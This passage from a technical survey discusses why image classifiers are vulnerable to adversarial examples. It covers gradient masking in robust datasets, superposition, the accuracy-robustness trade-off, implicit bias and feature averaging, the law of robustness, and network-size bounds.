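where X and Y are the training images and labels, and K contains the similarities. The formula makes it possible to compute gradients with respect to the training data. Their method, adv-KIP, then works as follows:

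1. Start with a set of real training images, for example 40,000 from CIFAR-10.
2. Draw a separate batch of real images and use PGD to perturb them against the classifier that the formula gives.
3. Change the pixels and labels of the training set slightly, to reduce the classifier's loss on the perturbed batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to a few hundred passes.

This is adversarial training that optimizes the dataset instead of the weights. A small convolutional network trained normally on the resulting CIFAR-10 images seemed very robust at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but it was much less robust when tested with AutoAttack.

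| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on adv-KIP images | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training on robustified images | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The middle row uses the method of Ilyas and colleagues, with features from an ℓ∞-trained network. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the ℓ2 dataset that Ilyas's group published. Under AutoAttack, four network designs trained on that dataset kept between 0.2% and 7% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and between 7% and 26% at a budget of 0.25.

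The cause was gradient masking. The networks had become extremely confident about almost every image, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanished, as it does when someone multiplies a network's scores by 1,000. Tsilivis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's components separately on the small network trained on the published dataset. PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 60%, but PGD with a loss based on a ratio of score differences reduced it to zero. Earlier defences had masked gradients by adding something to the network, such as rounding or randomness, whereas here the training images alone were enough to mask them.

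This doesn't directly refute the 48.2% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. They used a ResNet-50, which Tsilivis and colleagues did not test, and attacked it with a loss that does not flatten when the network is overconfident. Tsilivis and colleagues also chose each network's learning rate by its accuracy under PGD, which may have favoured networks with masked gradients. Even so, a dataset that contained only robust features should have made the designs they did test robust too. The relabelling experiment is unaffected, since it measures only clean accuracy. The stronger claim that robustness follows once the fragile features are gone from the data has lost most of its support.

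### Superposition

The feature view covers which patterns an attacker exploits, but not how a network represents them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that this representation is the main source of fragility.

Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 512 outputs has room for 512 perpendicular directions. It can store more features than that if their directions are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the others. This does little harm when only a few features are active at once, because the network can learn to ignore small signals.

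An attacker can make the small signals add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 raises the target by only 0.005, but raising all 100 raises it by 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as for the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that an attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur together in natural data, and that superposition is common in practice. An ImageNet ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

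Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The less often each feature is active, the more features such a network packs in. They trained 30 versions, varying how often the features were active, and found that those with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input, but vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

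For real networks, they had to rely on indirect measures. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet at four levels of robustness and trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of their layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. PGD examples also activated far more features than clean images did, 351 against 126 in the last group of layers. Single-step attacks barely raised the number in those layers.

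The evidence from the toy networks is fairly strong, but those networks reconstruct their input rather than classify it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that in real networks they cannot change superposition directly to test whether this affects robustness. Adversarial training might reduce superposition only as a side effect. A 2026 follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues for roughly this explanation, in which adversarial training makes networks abandon non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less superposition. It reports that adversarially trained networks consistently drop more features than ordinary ones, and that the dropped features interfere more with others than the retained ones do.

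Superposition also does not easily explain the fragility of CIFAR-10 networks. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 computes only ten class scores from the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, so the class directions need not overlap, yet ordinarily trained networks have no measurable robustness on this dataset. Superposition among features in earlier layers could still be responsible, but current evidence better supports it as a description of how attacks spread through a network than as the primary cause of fragility.

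### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

If non-robust features are useful, a network that ignores them should lose accuracy, and early experiments found such a loss. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered it to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Mixing clean and perturbed images at the largest budget recovered five points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by more than four points. With few MNIST training images, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, probably because the perturbed copies served as extra examples. This benefit faded as the training set grew.

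*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. This correlation is weak evidence that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because the comparison covered only ordinary networks and gives little indication of what a network trained for robustness could achieve.

TRADES, the 2019 variant of adversarial training whose early results depended on early stopping, treats the balance as a setting that the trainer can choose. As Tsilivis and colleagues state it, the loss is

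L(f(x), y) + λ·max_(x′) L(f(x), f(x′)),

where x′ ranges over the permitted perturbations of x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger λ favours robustness. The two terms correspond to an exact division of the errors:

robust error = clean error + share of images classified correctly but open to attack.

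This equation allows both parts to be zero. A trade-off appears only if reducing one part raises the other, which depends on the data and on how the network learns.

The leaderboard figures suggest that much of the early loss in clean accuracy came from the training methods of the time. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since Mądry's 2017 network, and Peng's 2023 network comes within 1.5 points of the undefended network's clean accuracy. That gap probably understates the loss, because an ordinary network of the same size as Peng's, trained on the same synthetic images, might be more accurate than the leaderboard's undefended network. On ImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy was still about 19 points in the comparison by Choi and colleagues.

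On CIFAR-10, most robust error now comes from images that networks classify correctly until they are perturbed. Peng's network has a robust error of about 28.9%, of which 22.2 points come from such images and 6.7 points from images it misclassifies without any attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for their distribution, where the reliable entry is wrong 5% of the time and only fragile entries can correct it. For the same to be true of photographs, there would have to be images whose class can be detected only from patterns that a permitted perturbation can reverse, and there may be a few. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features. But the images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier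 of those images to exist, and nobody has shown that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs in general. Most likely, a small part of the trade-off is unavoidable and most of it results from training.

A network can also learn non-robust features when it doesn't need them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem with many perfectly accurate classifiers, one of which is also perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss still produces a fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. Both classifiers fit the data, so the training procedure determines which one the network learns.

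## The view that gradient descent selects fragile solutions

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists and a network could represent it, training may produce a fragile one. Networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to attribute adversarial vulnerability to networks being too linear. Earlier explanations had pointed to extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Engineers prefer nearly linear components because gradient descent trains them easily. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, z), which is a straight line on either side of zero. If the whole network is close to linear over the range of changes an attacker is allowed to make, many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output, just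 as they do in a linear classifier.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Its main evidence is that the fast gradient sign method works on them, although the method finds the worst perturbation exactly only for linear functions. On CIFAR-10 images, the method made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of inputs, with an average confidence of 97% in the wrong answers. The paper also reports that radial basis function networks, which are much less linear, were more resistant. It concludes that there is a tension between making networks easy to train and making them resist attack. A deep network can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, but ordinary training does not require it to.

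The success of a one-step attack shows that networks are roughly linear over short distances, but it doesn't show that linearity makes them fragile. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) makes this objection. Extra pixels let an attacker shift the score further, but they can also strengthen the legitimate signal. Suppose each of n pixels is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and every weight is 1. The score is then 0.5n or −0.5n, and an attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε can shift it by at most εn. Changing the predicted class therefore requires an ε above 0.5, however large n is.

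Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between the classes is tilted so that it passes close to the data. For example, if the two classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a classifier that uses the sign of x₁ gets both right, and its boundary is at distance 1 from each. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ also gets both right, but its boundary is only about 0.01 away. The data do not vary along x₂, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one classifier over the other.

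Both classifiers give the point (1, 0) a score of 1, but the first's weight vector has length 1 and the second's has length 100. A penalty on large weights would therefore favour the first and remove the tilt. Tanay and Griffin found that suitable regularisation prevents the strongest adversarial examples for linear classifiers. Gradient descent tends to find small weights even without a penalty, so one might expect it to find robust networks by itself.

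### Implicit bias

The implicit bias of a training algorithm is its tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Theorists usually study it in gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The usual classification losses never quite reach zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores always reduces the loss further, so the weights keep growing and only their direction converges.

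Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out which directions are possible. Their theorem applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it. If gradient flow classifies all the training examples correctly at some point, the weights θ converge in direction to a candidate solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example.

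The labels y_i are +1 or −1, and f is the network's score. "Candidate" means the weights satisfy the first-order (KKT) conditions for a minimum but may not be the true minimum. Gradient flow tends toward weights that give a large margin relative to their size.

For a linear classifier, finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 is the same as maximizing ℓ2 robustness on the training set. A score of at least 1 puts an example at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the greatest distance. In a network with hidden layers, the size of the weights no longer determines that distance.

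### A proof that training reaches a fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives conditions under which the two goals conflict. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The training set has m points of length √d in d dimensions. The points must be nearly perpendicular to one another, m must be small enough compared with d, and each label must apply to a substantial fraction of the points.

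A simple example shows the conflict. Let there be d training points, where the ith point has √d in position i and zeros elsewhere, and give half of them each label. Two networks with one neuron per point both score exactly +1 or −1 on every point:

- **Robust network:** neuron j has weights 2x_j/d and bias −1. The negative bias keeps it silent on every other point.
- **Fragile network:** neuron j has weights x_j/d and no bias. Its input on every other point is exactly zero, so the slightest push can activate it.

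In the robust network, any perturbation shorter than √d/2 affects only one neuron and cannot change the answer. In the fragile network, an attacker can change the answer by adding a small multiple of every point from the opposite class. The d/2 opposing neurons then output 4/d each, for a total of 2, which moves the score from +1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2, whatever the dimension. With d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the robust network withstands perturbations up to length 27.7, while one of length 2.8 is enough to change the fragile network's answer. The fragile network has smaller weights and no biases, so it does better on the margin problem above.

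Vardi and colleagues then proved that, under their conditions on the data, every network that gradient flow can converge to is fragile. At a KKT point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, with signs that depend on their labels. Because the points are nearly perpendicular, subtracting the vector Σ y_i x_i from an input weakens or leaves unchanged every neuron that supports the class +1, and strengthens the neurons that oppose it. The attacker needs to subtract only about 1/m of each point, a perturbation of length about √(d/m), whereas a robust network withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d.

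The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, fools the network on every training point. Because the perturbation depends only on the data, it also fools every other such network, regardless of the network's width or starting weights. The theorem thus reproduces two known facts about real adversarial examples: they transfer between networks, and a single perturbation can fool a network on many images.

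The proof covers only training points, and it applies only when there are fewer of them than input dimensions. In experiments with random points and random labels, Vardi and colleagues trained on up to d^1.5 points, where d is the number of input dimensions, which is far more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the points had nearly the smallest margin, and one small perturbation changed the network's answer on all of these. Networks with 100 neurons were about as fragile as networks with 8,000.

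### Clustered data

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new test examples by replacing the single points with k clusters. Each cluster has one label and a centre of length √d, and its examples are the centre plus random noise. The centres are nearly perpendicular, so the clusters are far apart.

"The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias" studies two-layer ReLU networks trained on d-dimensional data that fall into k clusters. It proves that about ln²(d) training examples per cluster are enough for gradient flow to reach high clean accuracy, provided that it fits the training data. A robust network also exists, with one neuron per cluster and negative biases, and changing its answer takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. But if each class has a substantial fraction of the clusters, gradient flow converges to a network for which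 a perturbation of length about √(d/k) changes the answer on almost every test example.

A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Its weight vector is the sum of all the cluster centres, with a minus sign for those in the negative class, divided by d. This vector gives each centre a score of +1 or −1, but its length is √(k/d), so each centre is only √(d/k) from the boundary. The classifier is sensitive to changes in the direction of every cluster at once, whereas the robust network is sensitive only to the direction of the cluster that the input belongs to. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained networks have the same weakness, although they are not linear.

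A shortage of data cannot explain this failure. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier built from the same training examples withstands perturbations proportional to √d. The examples therefore contain enough information for a robust classifier, but gradient flow does not use it. Although the data are artificial, this result shows that fragility does not always come from having too few examples.

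### Feature averaging

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that neurons in these fragile networks merge all the clusters of a class into one average direction. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for a network whose second layer stays fixed and whose weights start very small. They showed that after a finite number of steps, the weight vector of every neuron that supports a class is close to a multiple of the sum of that class's cluster centres.

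Four clusters are enough to see the effect. Put the centres at distance 1 along four perpendicular axes, with the first two in the positive class and the others in the negative class. The averaging network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃ + x₄).

At the first centre, (1, 0, 0, 0), the score is 1. Subtracting t from the first two entries and adding t to the last two changes the score to (1 − 2t) − 2t = 1 − 4t, which reaches zero at t = 1/4. The perturbation then has length 2t = 0.5. With K clusters, the same calculation gives a length of 1/√K.

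Even with the clusters kept apart, an attacker can still slightly activate all the opposing neurons if each cluster has its own ordinary ReLU neuron with no bias. To prevent this, the network also has to suppress weak activations. It can do so with a negative bias or by raising each neuron's output to a power, since cubing 0.1 gives 0.001. The table gives the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero at a cluster centre, with half of the clusters in each class.

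| Clusters | Averaged neurons | One ReLU neuron per cluster | One neuron per cluster, output cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Two centres are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so 0.71 is half the distance between them. No classifier could do better at both centres.

Min and Vidal attribute the averaging to early training. When the initial weights are very small, neurons first rotate and only later grow. An ordinary ReLU neuron that supports the positive class is pulled equally by every positive cluster that activates it, so it turns towards their average.

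### Changing the activation function

This explanation suggested a remedy. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, which outputs

ReLU(wᵀx)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, the pull of each cluster is multiplied by the square of the cosine of its angle to the neuron. If the cosines for two clusters are 0.6 and 0.3, the nearer cluster pulls four times as hard. The neuron turns towards that cluster, which strengthens the cluster's pull further, so different neurons tend to settle on different clusters.

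In 2024 this was partly a conjecture, supported by simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The ordinary network learned only the two class averages, while the network with p = 3 learned all ten cluster centres and was much more robust. Min and Vidal later proved a version of the claim in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), showing that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for perpendicular Gaussian clusters without adversarial examples in training.

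They also tried the 2024 method on real images. One task was to decide whether an MNIST digit is even or odd, so each digit is a natural cluster. Networks with larger p were more robust to an ℓ∞ attack and had slightly higher clean accuracy. In another test, they grouped the 256 classes of Caltech256 photographs into ten arbitrary classes and trained a small network on features from a pretrained ResNet-152. A larger p again improved accuracy and robustness.

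However, the MNIST networks did not learn individual digits, and a larger p also helped on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the classes have no obvious internal clusters. The theory may therefore not explain the improvement. Cubing a neuron's output also flattens its gradient near zero, which could cause gradient masking. The parity test used a gradient attack, so repeating it with a gradient-free attack would be a useful check.

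### Giving the network finer labels

Li and colleagues trained the same network to name the cluster each example came from instead of its class, then added up its probabilities for the clusters in each class to get a two-class answer. They proved that, under their assumptions, neurons then align with single clusters and the two-class answer withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d.

Finer labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but is still fragile, because each of its neurons mixes in the other clusters of its class. Gradient descent avoids that solution, so its implicit bias helps robustness here. Whether the bias is harmful depends on what the network is trained to predict.

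For a test on photographs, they merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and retrained the last layers of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10. The new neurons responded about equally to all five original classes in their group when trained with two-class labels, but specialised when trained with ten-class labels. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ten-class labels was also more robust to PGD attacks on the two-class task than one trained on two-class labels. The same happened when they grouped MNIST digits into odd and even.

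This is direct evidence of feature averaging in a deep network, at least in its last layers. But CIFAR-10 networks normally train on all ten class labels and still have no measurable robustness at the standard budgets, so the extra labels improve robustness only relative to training with two classes. Perhaps the clusters that matter are much finer than the classes, such as breeds, poses or backgrounds. Li and colleagues cite other work in which labelling object parts improved robustness, which fits this idea.

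### From two layers to deep networks

The theorem about margins covers many deep ReLU networks, but the proofs of fragility cover only networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that resembles photographs loosely at best. The proofs also require very restrictive conditions. Frei's assumptions allow at most nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions, even if the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise is so small that a typical example is only distance 1 from its centre. Li and colleagues' proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. These conditions are probably stricter than necessary, since the same averaging appeared in their simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

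Photographs may fit the assumptions better after a network has processed them. Min and Vidal found that the pretrained features of Caltech256 images form clusters. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses such approximate clusters to build classifiers with robustness certificates. But an attacker changes pixels, and a small change in pixels can become a large change in features, so a classifier that is robust in feature space can still be fragile on images.

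Averaging also seems too weak to explain how fragile real networks are. In the cluster model, the attacker's perturbation is about 1/√k of the input's length. A space of 3,072 dimensions has room for at most 3,072 perpendicular centres, so by this rough estimate the perturbation could not fall below 1.8% of the input's length. That is about 90 times the 0.02% that Fawzi and colleagues measured for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Averaging in successive layers might multiply the effect, but nobody has proved that it does.

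Another difficulty is that most of these theorems describe where training would end up after infinite time. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies how quickly gradient descent approaches that limit in a two-neuron network trained on two points, −1 and +1. In this case, the limit is the most robust solution, with the boundary at 0. The paper proves that, for almost every starting point, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

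So a favourable implicit bias may take effect too late to help. By the same reasoning, training on a real network may stop long before the network reaches the fragile limits that Vardi's and Frei's groups describe. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate to push the loss below 10⁻³⁰. The feature-averaging theorem avoids this problem because it applies after a finite number of steps.

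Adversarial training tests the general view on real images, because it changes only the objective. In theory, this changes which solution gradient descent favours for linear classifiers. According to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), gradient descent on the worst-case logistic loss tends towards the direction with the largest margin after the attack. Schmidt's adversarially trained network robustly fitted nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images, so robust fits exist and ordinary gradient descent does not select them. But a bias towards fragile fits of the training data cannot explain why that network did much worse on test images.

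## The view that robust classifiers need larger networks or more computation

Limited network size or computing time could keep robust accuracy low even with adversarial training. A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent with some choice of weights. A better training method cannot help if that range contains no robust classifier. Even if it does contain one, finding the right weights may take longer than any practical algorithm can run.

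### Wider networks

Suppose a straight line separates the training points of two classes. To resist an ℓ∞ attacker, the classifier must give the right answer throughout a small square around each point, and there may be no straight line that separates the squares of one class from those of the other. Mądry and colleagues argued from this picture that robust classification needs a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network.

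Mądry's group tested the idea on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the width of a small network. The narrowest version had 2 filters (small pattern detectors) in its first layer and 4 in its second, followed by a hidden layer of 64 neurons. Small networks trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.3 gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell. The group also compared a CIFAR-10 network with a version about ten times as wide, and again the larger network fitted the perturbed images better.

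In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read approximate figures from the MNIST plot. Robust accuracy rises sharply from about 10%, which is no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters (adjustable weights), then slowly to about 95% at 3 million. The attack behind these figures was probably fairly weak. A network with 16 times the starting width kept only 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

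The experiment is good evidence that small networks are hard to train robustly. It is weaker evidence that they cannot represent a robust classifier, because training can fail to find one even when the network could represent it. Schmidt's network fitted nearly all of its training images under attack, so a lack of capacity to fit the training images cannot explain the low robust test accuracy of large CIFAR-10 networks.

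### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a relation between a model's size and its Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Suppose there are n training examples in d dimensions, with inputs of length about 1 and labels between −1 and +1. The labels contain some noise, so even the best predictor has an average squared error of σ² on new examples. If a model with p parameters has a training error of σ² − γ or less, it has fitted some of the noise. The law of robustness states that, with high probability, every such model f satisfies

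Lip(f) ≥ C · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C hides a constant and logarithmic factors.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The factor √(nd/p) is about 55 for a model with one parameter per image, falls to 10 at 1.5 million parameters, and reaches 1 only at 154 million. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, an attacker needs a change of length at least 1, which is the length of the input itself, to bring an output of +1 down to zero. With a constant of 55, a change of length 0.018 could be enough.

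The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are +1 or −1 at random and the model must fit all of them exactly:

1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing any data. The proof assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which the output of any smooth function is nearly always close to its average. The function therefore cannot output +1 on a substantial share of inputs and −1 on another. One of the two outputs has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
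2. About half of the examples have the label that f rarely outputs. The chance that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
3. Now allow a choice among N functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. A model with p parameters offers a limited choice. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, there are at most 2^(32p) different models, so log N is about 22p. Up to constants, p must therefore be at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

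A simple construction shows that about nd parameters can also be enough. Store every training input and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and let

f(x) = Σ y_i · g(‖x − x_i‖),

where g is a smooth bump that falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so each bump covers only its own training point. The function fits every label and changes slowly everywhere.

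However, this function is useless as a classifier. A new random point is about 1.41 from every stored point, so the function outputs zero there. The law concerns how well a model fits the training data and how smooth it is, and a model can do well on both without classifying any new example correctly.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that robust training error can be much lower than robust test error. If a function fits the training labels exactly and has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker who moves each input by at most ρ can raise its squared training error to at most (Lρ)². But its error on new examples is at least σ², with or without an attack. With σ² = 0.25, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.01 and the robust test error is at least 0.25. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between training error, smoothness and robust test error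 a "fantastic open problem".

### Whether the law describes image classifiers

The figure of 154 million parameters is an estimate of scale, not a proven minimum. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with explicit constants, which Peter did not try to optimise. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, with every other quantity set as favourably as possible, this version guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters.

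The estimate depends on what counts as d. Bubeck and Sellke expect photographs to behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than pixel values. Prach and Lampert estimate about 28 dimensions for CIFAR-10, which lowers nd to 1.4 million. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which is eight times more than the law requires with that estimate, but fourteen times too few if d is the number of pixel values. The right value of d may lie between these two, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions than they do.

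The factor of d also comes entirely from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption. According to Peter's summary of its results, the lower bound for models with bounded weights becomes proportional to √(n/p), so smooth fitting needs only about one parameter per example. A second bound, n^(1/d), holds for models of any size, but for CIFAR-10 it is only 1.004 with d = 3,072 and about 1.5 with d = 28. Whether smooth fitting needs 50,000 parameters or 154 million therefore depends on how strongly photographs concentrate, which nobody has measured well.

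The other assumptions matter less, but they also limit what the law says about practice:

- The model has to fit noise. A trainer who stops once the training error reaches the noise level escapes the law, and Bubeck and Sellke cite the success of early stopping against robust overfitting as support.
- The weights must not be enormous. Otherwise a few weights could encode a whole dataset in their digits, and Bubeck and Sellke prove that the law fails for some networks with three layers.
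- The law measures squared error and ℓ2 distance, whereas most experiments use classification and ℓ∞ attacks. Peter reports a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues for classifiers, in which the greatest possible average distance to the boundary grows in proportion to size, where the original law suggests the square root of size.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks, though they call the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images, and they guessed that its effective dimension is between 15 and 150, so by the law a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry's experiment, robust accuracy rose between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The estimate roughly matches this result and is much closer than the old rule of one parameter per example, but the tenfold range for the dimension makes a rough match easy to get.

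"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. The robustly trained networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, so the paper suggests that robust ImageNet models may not have existed because nobody had trained a large enough network. But one published estimate that it cites puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. Multiplying that by the 14 million images would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, which is within the range already tried.

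The law does fit the consistent experimental finding, noted by Bubeck and Sellke, that larger networks improve robustness more than they improve ordinary accuracy. One reason to expect this is that the law allows smoother fits as p grows to nd, well past the number of parameters needed to fit the data at all.

Size alone is not enough to make a network robust, though. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) showing that random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained, remain fragile however large they are. In Vardi's experiments, much wider networks were also about as fragile as narrow ones.

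A trainer also cannot avoid the law by distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate a large one. Bubeck and Sellke prove that choosing the small network's weights from among those of a large one improves the trade-off only by a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. This result restricts students that fit noisy labels smoothly, but implies little about a student that makes a few training errors and still generalises well.

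### Networks of exponential size

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies robust test accuracy directly. It first shows that robustly fitting a finite training set takes fairly few parameters. If images of different classes are far enough apart, a ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify all n training examples correctly under attack, where d is the input dimension. In the worst case, the network needs at least about √(nd) parameters, or 12,400 for CIFAR-10, while ordinary memorisation needs only about √n.

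But they prove in their main theorem that robust accuracy on new examples can require a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even when a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly. The construction resembles Prach and Lampert's lookup table, but each of the first d − 1 coordinates has K possible values instead of two. The last coordinate reveals the label, but an attacker can again erase it with a tiny change, so a robust classifier must encode the table.

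Prach and Lampert counted the examples needed to learn such a table. Li and colleagues instead count the parameters needed to store it, using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If networks of some size can achieve 90% robust accuracy for every table, they must be able to produce very many different labellings. The proof combines these networks into one larger network and shows that its VC dimension is at least 0.05·K^(d−1). A network's VC dimension grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the number of parameters must be exponential in d. The same argument applies to any other kind of model whose VC dimension grows only polynomially with its number of parameters.

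As with Prach and Lampert's problem, the argument depends on the table being arbitrary, and the labels of photographs are far more orderly. Another theorem in the same paper shows that when the classes are known only to be well separated, even ordinary accuracy with no attacker can require networks of exponential size. In practice, ordinary networks reach 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so photographs must have structure that the theorem does not assume. Li and colleagues accept this and require linear separability in their main theorem so that ordinary classification is easy, but they do not give the robust part of the problem any comparable structure.

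They then assume that the data lie on a manifold with k dimensions, far fewer than d. The necessary size is now exponential in k, and a network exponential in roughly k·log d is enough. The effect on the numbers is drastic. Yang's closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels was about s = 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Ignoring constant factors, the two lower bounds are

s^(−(d−1)/6) and (s·√(d/k))^(−k/2).

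The first bound is about 10³⁴⁷ parameters for d = 3,072, while the second is far less than one parameter for k = 28 and so doesn't rule out any network. The manifold results also assume that the attacker can move an input only along the manifold, and Fawzi's measurements suggest that most of an ordinary network's extra fragility is to perturbations that leave it.

Li and colleagues conjecture that the low robust test accuracy seen in practice is caused by limited expressive power, not by a flaw in existing algorithms. Their theorems show that this could happen but give no reason to think that it does on CIFAR-10. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues more modestly that a network minimising its training error will fit simple features first and ignore complex robust ones. On this account, a network could be large enough to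 represent robust features and still not learn them.

### Tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, lists four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm. Their evidence against the data explanation is the theorem about finite lists of classifiers described earlier. Their main result gives a task for which finding a robust classifier takes too much computation.

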